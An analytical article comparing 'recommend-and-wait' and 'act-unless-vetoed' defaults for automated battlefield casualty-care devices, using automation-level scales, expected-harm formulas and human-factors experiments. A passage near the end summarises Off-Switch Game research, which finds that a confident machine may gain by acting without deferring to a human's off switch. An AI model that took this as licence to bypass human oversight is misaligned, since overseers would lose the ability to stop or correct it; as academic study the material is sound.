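# Act Unless Vetoed or Recommend and Wait: Default Behaviour in Automated Casualty Care Devices

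## The two defaults and the devices they govern

Automated casualty care devices use measurements from an injured person to select a treatment, or an order of treatment, with little or no work by a clinician. Some only display advice, while others drive an infusion pump or tighten a tourniquet. The U.S. Army Institute of Surgical Research, a military laboratory in Texas, has built several, largely because a medic near the front line may have more wounded people than they can treat at once.

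Every automated casualty care device needs a default, meaning a rule for what happens if no human responds to a proposed action. Under recommend-and-wait, the device proposes the action and does nothing until a human approves it. Under act-unless-vetoed, the device announces the action and carries it out unless a human stops it.

Suppose a medic has three wounded soldiers in a cellar. One of them is on a pump that reads his blood pressure every minute and gives him blood at 50 millilitres a minute. His mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, drops to 52 millimetres of mercury against a target of 65, and the pump's software computes a new flow of 150 millilitres a minute. The medic is packing another soldier's wound and cannot let go for four minutes.

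In both versions, the medic does nothing with the pump before reaching the casualty. With recommend-and-wait, the screen shows the new rate beside an approval button and the flow stays at 50. By the time the medic arrives, the casualty has received 400 millilitres less than the software computed, which is a serious shortfall if he is bleeding. With act-unless-vetoed, the pump sounds a tone, counts down for perhaps twenty seconds and goes to 150. That is the better outcome if the drop in pressure was real. If the cuff had slipped, the casualty has received roughly 370 millilitres of scarce blood he did not need, and raising the pressure before a surgeon has closed the wound can restart the bleeding.

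The difference between the two defaults depends on the response probability q, the chance that a medic answers the prompt in time. Let a be the chance that a medic who answers wants the treatment. Under recommend-and-wait, the device treats with probability qa. Under act-unless-vetoed, it treats unless a medic vetoes, so the probability is 1 − q(1 − a). The difference is 1 − q. The default therefore has no effect if the medic always answers, and it alone determines whether the device treats if there is no medic. This calculation assumes that medics answer as often, and judge as well, when vetoing as when approving, which is far from obvious.

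### The scale of automation

The two defaults are adjacent levels on a ten-level scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised the scale while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints the shortened version that Sheridan published in 1992. The right-hand column below applies each level to the pump in the cellar.

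| Level | What the computer does | The pump in the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The medic works out and sets every flow |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Shows every fluid and flow available |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Shows two or three suitable flows |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Shows 150; the medic sets it by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the human approves | Shows 150 and changes when the medic presses a button |
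| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Counts down, then changes to 150 |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Changes to 150, then sounds a tone |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Changes; the medic finds out by opening the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it | Changes; reports only what its software classes as important |
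| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Changes and accepts no override |

Recommend-and-wait is level 5 and act-unless-vetoed is level 6. At level 7, the medic cannot prevent the action, and can turn the pump back down only after some of the blood has gone in.

Human factors researchers make the same distinction under different names. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, defines management by consent as automation that cannot act without the pilot's explicit consent, and management by exception as automation that can start actions on its own. Management by exception covers any automation that acts by itself and that a human can override, so it includes levels 7 to 9 as well as level 6. Act-unless-vetoed is the strict form of this, in which the device gives a warning before it acts.

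Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to factory management in the late nineteenth century. They quote Frederick Taylor's advice of 1911 that a manager should see only summaries, with the especially good and especially bad exceptions already marked by an assistant. They put working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, but if they stepped in late, they took over a situation that was already getting worse.

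Dekker and Woods also complain that the ten levels don't explain how a person should decide whether to intervene. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell how their actions would interfere with corrections the system was already making, and often let faults grow. A medic looking at a pump halfway through correcting a pressure drop has much the same problem. The analogy is imperfect, because the supervisors had to spot trouble themselves or rely on an alarm, whereas a device at level 6 at least announces what it will do and when. The medic still has to judge the proposal in seconds, without having followed what led up to it.

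*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a machine's work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Inagaki's example is the collision avoidance system in airliners, which detects other aircraft and picks a manoeuvre, such as a climb, without help. Its decision function is nevertheless at level 4, because pilots may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. Its action function is also at level 4, because the system has no mechanical means of moving the aircraft.

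Medical device standards make a similar division. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* reports that the International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy lists generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A default governs the step between selecting and executing, so a pump that reads pressures and computes flows by itself can still be a recommend-and-wait device.

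### Triage recommenders and resuscitation controllers

The first of the two device families that matter most here is the triage recommender, software that proposes a casualty's urgency category, or the order in which a medic should treat or evacuate several casualties. It covers acquisition, analysis and decision, and leaves implementation, such as carrying the stretcher, to people. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of tools that check a patient's drug lists for discrepancies, likewise maps the core task onto the first three functions and puts implementation outside it. A triage recommender still has a default. Either the proposed category stands and the evacuation request goes out unless the medic changes it, or nothing leaves the device until the medic confirms.

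Resuscitation controllers measure blood pressure or similar signals and set the flow of fluid, blood or drugs. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) describe the common structure in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*: a sensor, a controller that compares the reading with a target, and an actuator such as a pump. They call this a closed loop when measurements change the treatment without a human step.

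The adaptive resuscitation controller from the Army laboratory shows how the loop runs. Rodgers, Berard and colleagues (2024), in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, tested it on anaesthetised pigs after a controlled bleed. It starts by infusing 100 millilitres over a minute and records how far the pressure rises. That gives a slope, ΔP/ΔV, in millimetres of mercury per millilitre. The designers had already settled on a pace of recovery, ΔP/ΔT, of 6 millimetres of mercury a minute. The flow follows by division:

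flow = (ΔP/ΔT) ÷ (ΔP/ΔV)

If the first 100 millilitres raised the pressure by 5, the slope is 0.05 and the flow is 6 ÷ 0.05, or 120 millilitres a minute. The controller refits the slope after each step, because a casualty's response changes as the vessels fill. It stops the flow once the pressure reaches the target. In the pig study it received one pressure reading a minute, to imitate an arm cuff. Software filled the gaps by extending a line through the last two readings, which gave the controller a new estimate every 15 seconds.

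Avital and colleagues sort such systems into three kinds. A decision support system computes an adjustment but lacks a direct connection to the sensor, the pump or both, so a clinician types in readings or sets the flow by hand. The Burn Navigator, for example, is a decision support system that uses burned patients' urine output to recommend an hourly fluid rate. A provider-in-the-loop system can have every connection it needs, but a clinician must approve each adjustment before the system applies it. A closed-loop system applies adjustments without waiting for approval. Of the ten systems in their review, seven were closed loop, two were decision support and one was provider-in-the-loop.

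On the ten-level scale, decision support corresponds to level 4, provider-in-the-loop control to level 5 and closed-loop control to level 7 or higher. A controller that announces each change and leaves time for a veto is at level 6, which few studies of controllers have examined.

Avital and colleagues also point out that the algorithm can be virtually the same in all three. Removing the approval step turns a provider-in-the-loop system into an autonomous one. Systems can also change in the other direction. The Acumen fluid management system began as a full closed loop, but Edwards Lifesciences sold it as decision support. Both systems in the review with approval from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration were decision support, which the reviewers say regulators generally regard as safer and easier to approve. The default in a commercial product may therefore reflect ease of approval more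 than evidence about which default is better for patients.

In all ten systems, a clinician set the target, so consent does not have to mean answering a prompt for each action. A controller that can recompute its flow every 15 seconds would generate up to four prompts a minute if each change needed approval, leaving a medic time for little else. The medic can instead approve something larger, such as a target pressure or a whole course of treatment. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisory program for a tourniquet and a pump. Once a person starts it, the program tightens the tourniquet, infuses to the target pressure and keeps checking, all without further approval.

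### Where the medic is

Blood loss plays a part in 91% of preventable deaths among military casualties before they reach hospital, according to figures that Rodgers and colleagues cite, so rapid treatment matters. Citing the war in Ukraine, where neither side can count on control of the air, they expect the wounded in such wars to stay at or near the point of injury for longer than in earlier conflicts. They also expect more mass casualty events because of the munitions in use. These predictions date from late 2024 and come from a laboratory that develops devices that would help, but the reasoning about control of the air seems sound.

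Longer waits produce three situations, and a default can behave very differently in each.

A medic may be beside the casualty and able to see the screen, but overloaded with tasks and alarms. An overloaded medic answers late or not at all, or presses the button without reading.

A medic may be nearby with another casualty, as in the cellar. The medic may hear the pump's tone but cannot see the screen or the patient, and has to leave the other casualty to answer it. The pump's software does not account for the harm that leaving could do.

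The medic may also be absent, either because they have moved on during a long wait at the point of injury or because the evacuation vehicle carries casualties without an attendant. The probability of a response is then close to zero, unless somebody can answer by radio, and recommend-and-wait effectively leaves the pump on its last setting.

A device need not keep the same default across all three. Inagaki argues that a fixed division of work between people and machines fails because people tire and come under time pressure, and describes adaptive automation, in which control shifts with workload, performance and surroundings. A pump could wait for approval while the medic is beside it and switch to a countdown when the medic walks away. A person or a machine must then decide when to switch, which Inagaki regards as one of the hardest questions in the field.

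### What makes up a default

Two devices at level 6 can still behave quite differently, depending on how their designers set the trigger, the announcement, the window, the no-response action and the undo. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgical robotics, makes a similar recommendation for robots in the operating theatre. Each automated function should come with a statement of its operating conditions, its handover plan, its override rights and the person accountable for it.

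The trigger is the condition that makes the device propose an action. In its monitoring phase, Snider and colleagues' program checks every 15 seconds whether mean arterial pressure has fallen below 85 and whether the tourniquet has lost more than a third of its air pressure. During an infusion, if arterial pressure takes twice as long to rise as predicted, the program flags a suspected haemorrhage and runs the pump at maximum flow. In bench tests on a loop of tubing with a simulated bleed of 240 millilitres a minute, the flag switched on and off repeatedly. This does limited harm under closed-loop control, where the flow moves up and down, but with recommend-and-wait the medic would get a string of contradictory prompts from the same trigger.

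The device announces what it is about to do, and the timing of the announcement matters as much as its loudness. Inagaki describes airliners that delay the engine-fire bell during takeoff until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached the speed at which the crew commits to flying. The designers judged that an earlier bell would do more harm than good. A pump cannot time its tone as well because it has no sensor to detect whether the medic's hands are inside a wound.

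The veto window is the time between the device's announcement and its action. The collision avoidance system gives pilots about 5 seconds to begin a manoeuvre, but they are already in their seats with their hands near the controls. A medic two casualties away needs longer, and at the bleeding rate in the bench test, the casualty loses another 240 millilitres of blood for every minute of the window. Recommend-and-wait has no veto window, but it can have a time-out, the moment when the device stops waiting for an answer.

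The no-response action is what the device does after the time-out. In the simplest versions, a recommend-and-wait device continues as before and an act-unless-vetoed device goes ahead. Designers can also choose an intermediate action, such as a louder prompt, a call to another person or a smaller dose. Doing nothing is also a treatment, since the pump in the cellar keeps running at 50.

Undo is whatever the device or the medic can do to reverse the action. A pump can return to its old flow within seconds, but the fluid already in the veins stays there. A medic can release a tourniquet, but the longer it has been on, the more it harms the limb. A needle through the chest wall leaves a hole. Similarly, on the MD-11 airliner, Douglas declined to fully automate any task that irreversibly affected the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

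## What decision models say about acting without an answer

### The argument over final authority

The case for recommend-and-wait usually rests on the principle that a person should have the last word over a machine. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) applies this principle to airliners. American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because the pilot bears final responsibility for the flight, and Billings concludes that the pilot must also command the automation. To do so, pilots must take an active part in the operation, which requires a steady flow of information. The automation must also behave predictably enough for pilots to notice a fault.

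Billings also has a practical reason for the principle. Aircraft and their automation sometimes fail in ways that no designer foresaw, as in the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and work by analogy when they have no relevant experience. On a battlefield, a medic might see that the blood pressure cuff has slipped, or suspect that a casualty's pressure is low because trapped air in the chest is squeezing the heart, which more blood will not fix. But if a task is so time-critical that people may not manage it, Billings accepts that automation must do it.

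Rouse (1988), an engineer who worked on adaptive aids for military cockpits, started from workload instead. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, he argues that when people most need an aid, they probably have "few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it. Rouse concludes that the aid will sometimes have to start helping on its own. His argument fits the medic in the cellar, who has both hands in a wound when recommend-and-wait requires a button press.

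Inagaki notes that computers fail, so if a computer has the authority to act, its operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. Act-unless-vetoed therefore saves a medic's attention only if the medic trusts the device enough to look away. In experiments he summarises, Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to switch on an automatic aid. But Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired people were less likely to switch the aid on, even when they were supposed to. A medic several hours into a mass casualty event is probably more like the tired group.

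Inagaki also reports a compromise that a U.S. National Research Council committee recommended for air traffic control. Machines should gather and analyse most of the information, and human controllers should make most of the decisions. The committee would allow a high degree of automation for low-risk decisions and much less for high-risk ones. That rule does not help much with a bleeding casualty, because changing the flow and leaving it alone both carry a high risk.

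### Expected value

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a quantitative criterion for such a choice. Much like signal detection theory, it distinguishes a miss, which is a failure to detect a real problem, from a false alarm, which is a report of a problem that does not exist. The user estimates how often the human and the machine each make these errors, how often the problem occurs (the prior probability), and the harms of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones. The job goes to whichever has the better expected value.

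Setting the cost of a correct decision to zero gives the standard form of the calculation:

expected harm = P × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − P) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

Here P is the prior probability, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose the problem is renewed bleeding, and a missed bleed causes 10 units of harm and a false alarm causes 5. A busy medic misses 30% of bleeds and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The device misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 15%. If bleeding has restarted in 40% of checks, the expected harm is 1.35 with the medic and 0.85 with the device. If it has restarted in only 10%, the figures are about 0.53 and 0.78, so the medic is the better choice. The two are equal at 20%. Only the frequency of bleeding differs between these cases, so a device that is the better choice for freshly wounded soldiers may not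 be on a quiet ward.

The criterion in this form assigns the whole job to one party, but at levels 5 and 6 the medic and the device share the decision, and the result depends on whether the medic answers. Sheridan and Parasuraman say their method can also compare modes of automation, and it extends naturally to the two defaults.

### Comparing the harm of the two defaults

The comparison below is an original calculation in the same spirit, not a published model. It uses six quantities:

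- p is the chance that the device's proposal is right.
- H is the harm of omitting a treatment that the casualty needs.
- h is the harm of giving a treatment that the casualty should not have.
- q is the response probability, as before.
- d is the chance that a medic who answers catches a wrong proposal.
- e is the chance that a medic who answers blocks a right one.

Under recommend-and-wait, the casualty misses a needed treatment if the medic does not answer, which has probability 1 − q, or if the medic answers and blocks it, which has probability qe. The device gives a wrong treatment only if the medic answers and fails to catch the error. The expected harm is therefore:

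harm under waiting = p[(1 − q) + qe]H + (1 − p)q(1 − d)h

Under act-unless-vetoed, the casualty misses a needed treatment only if the medic answers and blocks it. The device gives a wrong treatment if nobody answers, or if the medic answers and fails to catch the error:

harm under acting = pqeH + (1 − p)[(1 − q) + q(1 − d)]h

The terms in d and e appear in both lines, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other:

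harm under waiting − harm under acting = (1 − q)[pH − (1 − p)h]

The two defaults differ only when nobody answers. In that case, acting causes less harm than waiting if p is greater than h/(H + h), and more if p is smaller.

The two examples in the table show how much treatments can differ. The first column is an increase in fluid for a bleeding casualty, and the second is a dose of an opioid, a painkiller such as morphine, which can stop a casualty's breathing if the dose is wrong. All the numbers are invented for illustration. In both columns the medic answers 30% of the time, catches 80% of wrong proposals and blocks 10% of right ones.

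| | Extra fluid | Opioid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the proposal is right (p) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Harm of omitting a needed treatment (H) | 10 | 2 |
| Harm of a wrong treatment (h) | 5 | 30 |
| Value of p above which acting is better | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Expected harm under recommend-and-wait | 6.60 | 1.53 |
| Expected harm under act-unless-vetoed | 0.65 | 4.61 |
| Difference | +5.95 | −3.08 |

The device should give the fluid unless a medic objects, and withhold the opioid until a medic agrees. A less careful medic, who catches only 40% of wrong proposals and blocks 30% of right ones, would raise the expected harm from the fluid to 7.20 if the device waits for approval and 1.25 if it acts unless vetoed, but the difference would still be 5.95.

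The numbers are invented, so it matters how wrong they could be before the answer changes. Acting is better as long as h is less than p/(1 − p) times H. With p at 0.9, a needless increase in fluid would have to do more than nine times the harm of a missed one before waiting became the better default. That seems unlikely for a single change of flow in a casualty who is still bleeding, though less so if the blood is about to run out. For the opioid, with p at 0.8, the limit is four times the harm of a missed dose. For acting to be the better default, the harm of a wrong dose would have to fall from 30 to below 8, or the device would have to be right more than 94% of the time.

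### What the response probability does and does not change

In this calculation q affects the size of the difference but not its sign. If the medic is beside the casualty and answers 90% of prompts, the advantage of acting on the fluid shrinks from 5.95 to 0.85. If there is no medic, it grows to 8.5. For the opioid, the figure moves from −3.08 to −0.44 in the first case and −4.4 in the second. Overload therefore makes the choice of default matter more, but it does not favour act-unless-vetoed in general, because the better default still depends on the treatment.

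This somewhat weakens the case for a pump that changes its default when the medic leaves. If counting down is better for fluid when the medic is away, it is also slightly better when the medic is near. Switching therefore needs another reason, such as a wish to keep the medic in charge where doing so does little harm.

Distance can still change the sign indirectly, through H and h. Recommend-and-wait usually delays treatment until a medic next looks at the screen, so H is the harm of that delay. An hour at the old flow would harm the casualty in the cellar far more than four minutes did. The medic's absence also raises h for an opioid, because nobody is there to support the casualty's breathing.

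The chance that a proposal is right, p, is the share of the device's proposals that are right. It is easily mistaken for the device's accuracy, but it also depends on how common the problem is. The bleeding detector above misses 10% of bleeds and raises a false alarm in 15% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If bleeding has restarted in 10% of checks, then 9% of all checks produce a correct proposal and 13.5% produce a wrong one, so p is 0.4. That is above the fluid threshold of 0.33, so the device should act. The medic was the better judge at that rate of bleeding, but acting can still be the better default because the medic's judgement isn't used when a prompt goes unanswered. If bleeding has restarted in only 5% of checks, p drops to 0.24 and the device should wait.

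### The assumptions behind the comparison

The cancellation of d and e depends on medics behaving identically under both defaults, which laboratory experiments give reason to doubt. Suppose that a countdown makes medics hurry, so that they wrongly veto 25% of correct proposals, compared with the 10% they wrongly refuse when they can take their time. For a medic who answers 90% of prompts, the fluid result falls from +0.85 to about −0.37, and waiting becomes the better default. For a medic who answers 30%, it falls only from 5.95 to about 5.55. Differences in how medics behave under each default can therefore change which default is better when they are beside the casualty, but have little effect when they are busy elsewhere.

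Using a single value of p for answered and unanswered prompts is another simplification. The p in the final formula should be the chance that a proposal is right given that nobody answered it, and silence is sometimes evidence about that. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a car that keeps itself in lane and detects that the driver has stopped steering. The designers want it to hand the steering back to restore the driver's attention. At level 5 the car asks whether it should, and keeps steering if there is no reply. At level 6 it warns the driver and lets go after a few seconds. If the driver has not replied because of drowsiness, silence is a strong sign that letting go is the wrong action. If a medic is out of earshot, silence is not evidence about the casualty's blood pressure. A medic who is looking at the screen and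 does nothing might be declining the proposal.

The comparison also leaves out the blood a casualty loses during the veto window. A medic standing next to the pump could approve before the countdown would end, which would make recommend-and-wait faster. How long the window should be depends on this blood loss and on how much a longer window raises q.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is uncertain what a person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press an off switch. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Waiting has less advantage if the person makes errors, and acting at once can be better if the robot is confident and the person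 is a poor judge. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a machine that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational person, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is inefficient. The person in the game always answers, so the game cannot distinguish the two defaults unless it is extended to include silence. With the fluid numbers, acting at once is worth 8.5 units on average. Waiting for a medic who judges perfectly is worth 9 units if the medic answers and nothing if not, so waiting is better only if the medic answers more than 94% of prompts.

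### The rejected takeoff

None of these calculations includes time, which is the main subject of a model that Inagaki published in 2000. In the model, an airliner's engine fails during its takeoff run, and the pilot must either stop or take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which the crew knows beforehand. Once it has reached V1, the pilot should continue, because the aircraft might otherwise run off the end of the runway. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to close the throttles.

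Inagaki's model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misjudge them, and for pilots who hesitate because they cannot tell whether an alert is true. Under a trustful policy, a hesitating pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and under a distrustful policy, that it is working. The model includes three kinds of loss: an unnecessary stop, a mistaken takeoff that ends in an emergency landing, and an overrun after a late attempt to stop. Inagaki compares the expected loss for an automated system and for each kind of pilot, depending on when the alert comes.

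| When the alert comes | Expected loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Distrustful pilot no worse than trustful pilot, who is no worse than the automation | The pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can still start to stop in time | Distrustful pilot no worse than trustful pilot; the automation may be better or worse than either | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, and only the automation can start to stop in time | The same as in the row above | Depends on the situation |
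| Almost at V1, and neither can start to stop in time | Automation no worse than distrustful pilot, who is no worse than trustful pilot | The automation |

He concludes that authority over the decision should pass between the pilot and the automation according to the situation. The last row makes sense because the aircraft can no longer stop in time, so continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed. An automated system that always continues avoids the mistake a pilot could still make.

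Inagaki also found that changing the display could keep the pilot in charge in that last case. Conventional cockpits show "Engine failure", which the pilot has to translate into stopping before V1 or going after it. In the model, a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" makes the pilot's expected loss equal to the automation's. A flight simulator experiment he ran with Takae and Moray (1999) only partly supported this idea. The new display helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still happened when humans had full authority, while none happened when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff.

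For a pump, the useful part of the analogy is the comparison between the time left and the time a person needs. The prompt should also name the action, such as a flow of 150 millilitres a minute, as well as the symptom. The rest of the analogy is weaker. An airliner's speed is measurable to within a few knots and V1 is known, so everyone can agree on which row of the table applies. A bleeding casualty also reaches a point after which treatment comes too late, but no sensor displays it, and it differs from one person to the next. Ignoring a true alarm is also more dangerous for a distrustful medic's casualty, who keeps bleeding, than for a distrustful pilot's airliner, which can fly with one engine out.

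### Simulations of time and workload

The models so far count harm but not the effort of supervising the device, which was Rouse's concern. Inagaki describes a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) that measured both speed and effort. It covered a burst tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator, for which operators have a seven-step emergency procedure. One part shuts off the coolant in a particular pipe, and includes commanding a valve to close, moving it and checking its state. The researchers drew up networks of these small tasks, divided between operator and automation, for levels 5, 6 and 7. They ran the networks many times with random variation and different assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were.

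Level 6, which is act-unless-vetoed, had the shortest expected time to finish the sequence. Level 7 had the lowest mental workload, which the simulation estimated from the demands of the tasks at each moment. Level 5, which is recommend-and-wait, came first on neither. The workload result is the less favourable one for act-unless-vetoed. A countdown takes attention because somebody has to read the proposal before time runs out, and level 7 removes both that demand and the chance to prevent the action. A medic treating someone else may find a string of countdowns nearly as disruptive as a string of approval requests. It is hard to know how far the result applies to medics, because a trained crew in a control room sits in front of its displays and has one emergency to deal with.

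A second simulation, by Inagaki and Furukawa (2004), included operators whose attention drifts. A driver is using cruise control that follows the car in front, and that car suddenly brakes harder than the cruise control's ordinary braking can match. The simulation compared three responses. At level 4, the system sounds an alert and the driver has to brake. At level 6, it also brakes hard if the driver has not responded within a set time. At what Inagaki calls level 6.5, it brakes at the same moment as the alert. He and two colleagues had added this level to the scale in 1997 for emergencies, so that people would at least be alerted to what the machine was doing as it acted.

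The simulated drivers relied on the cruise control more as it kept working well, and their vigilance fell. When the car in front braked, they needed time to understand what was happening, and level 4 produced significantly more accidents than level 6 or level 6.5. This supports Rouse's position, with two reservations. Level 4 is a harder test for the human than recommend-and-wait, because the driver has to do the braking rather than just approve it. The reported result is also a count of accidents, so it does not show how often the automatic brake came on unnecessarily.

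## Laboratory experiments on approving and vetoing

The comparison of harms assumed that medics judge a proposal equally well under either default, but a small difference can change the result. With the invented opioid numbers and a medic who answers 90% of prompts, act-unless-vetoed would become the better default if the share of wrong doses medics caught were about eight percentage points higher when vetoing than when approving. Researchers have studied both tasks, mostly with pilots, air traffic controllers and students in simulators. Few have compared the two defaults directly, so much of the evidence covers one at a time.

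### What people miss when they approve

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots notice problems with actions they are asked to approve. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control about where and how high to fly. The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry out the clearances, and the pilots could reject the proposals. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to reject a proposal. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

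Two years earlier, Olson and Sarter (1999) had defined the two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another rule or constraint, or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an undesirable way. The pilots in the 2001 experiment missed implementation conflicts most, especially those in which the automation did more than they expected.

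Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of some flight computers that delete the altitude limits already stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means approaching from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits, and pilots often don't notice that the limits are gone. Olson's explanation is that pilots in highly automated cockpits look at the indications that should change if the system is doing what they asked. An extra action shows up elsewhere, where they have no reason to look.

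A resuscitation controller could mislead a medic in the same way. If approving a lower flow also lowers the pump's target pressure, the medic may see the flow drop as expected and leave without noticing that the target is now wrong. The approval prompt should therefore list every setting that will change, which is easy to do if the designers anticipate the problem.

Olson also reports on a feature that loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot, so pilots did not have to enter them. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the numbers by hand had probably helped pilots catch errors. If so, a medic who reads a recommended flow and sets it on the pump (level 4) may catch errors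 that a medic who presses an approval button (level 5) misses, but would have more work to do.

Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the flight computer page that would have revealed an error still overlooked it, which Olson blames on a cluttered page full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to spot the automation's inappropriate behaviour. He suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. Many medics would probably be in a similar position with a device they trained on once and seldom use.

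In the doctoral dissertation on this research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection of conflicts, as one would expect, but so was low trust in the automation. Telling medics to be suspicious of a device may therefore not make them better at checking it.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they approved a proposal. The 56 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions in range by itself. When something broke, such as a valve sticking open, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault, send the right repair order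 and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

The researchers split the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth had a recommend-and-wait aid, which proposed a diagnosis and a plan, then carried out the whole plan once the student confirmed it. After training, everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. All groups worked manually in the first and last blocks. The aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

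| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Carries out the plan on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to send the correct repair order | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range during faults | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the extra fault. The aids therefore improved performance when they were right and made it much worse when they were wrong. The difference between the three aided groups on the wrong diagnosis was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that approval made people either more or less careful than doing the repair themselves did.

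Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not checked it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers failed to fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on the earlier, correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. A device that makes the medic open the blood pressure trace before the approval button works might therefore achieve less than its designers hope.

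In a second experiment, 88 students used only the aid that acted on approval. Some received a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and others after 20, and half of each group had also seen the aid fail at the start. A failure affected the students more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses. The paper also describes earlier experiments on the same kind of task by Bahner and colleagues, in which 21% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. It seems sensible to let medics practise with a device that is sometimes wrong.

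The trained students took an average of 20.9 seconds to check a proposal and approve it, with the display in front of them and only two small tasks on the side. The pump in the cellar counts down for about 20 seconds, so many of these students would still have been checking when its veto window ended.

### Stepping in when a system acts by itself

Most forms of management by exception have no countdown, so people also have to work out whether there is anything to object to. Dekker and Woods examined that problem with a flight dispatcher, an airline pilot and four air traffic controllers who had nearly 14 years of experience on average. The researchers gave them invented handbook pages for the free-route system and showed them a static picture of a radar screen, with no time limit.

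In the incident the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports also stopped, just after its pilot had reported starting to climb. Nobody knew its height, or whether it would head for its home base or land somewhere nearer. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and that five miles might be twice the spacing needed. The next idea was to make every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, which would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning would have contained little information, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft was going to do. Finally, one controller asked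 whether they had to do anything.

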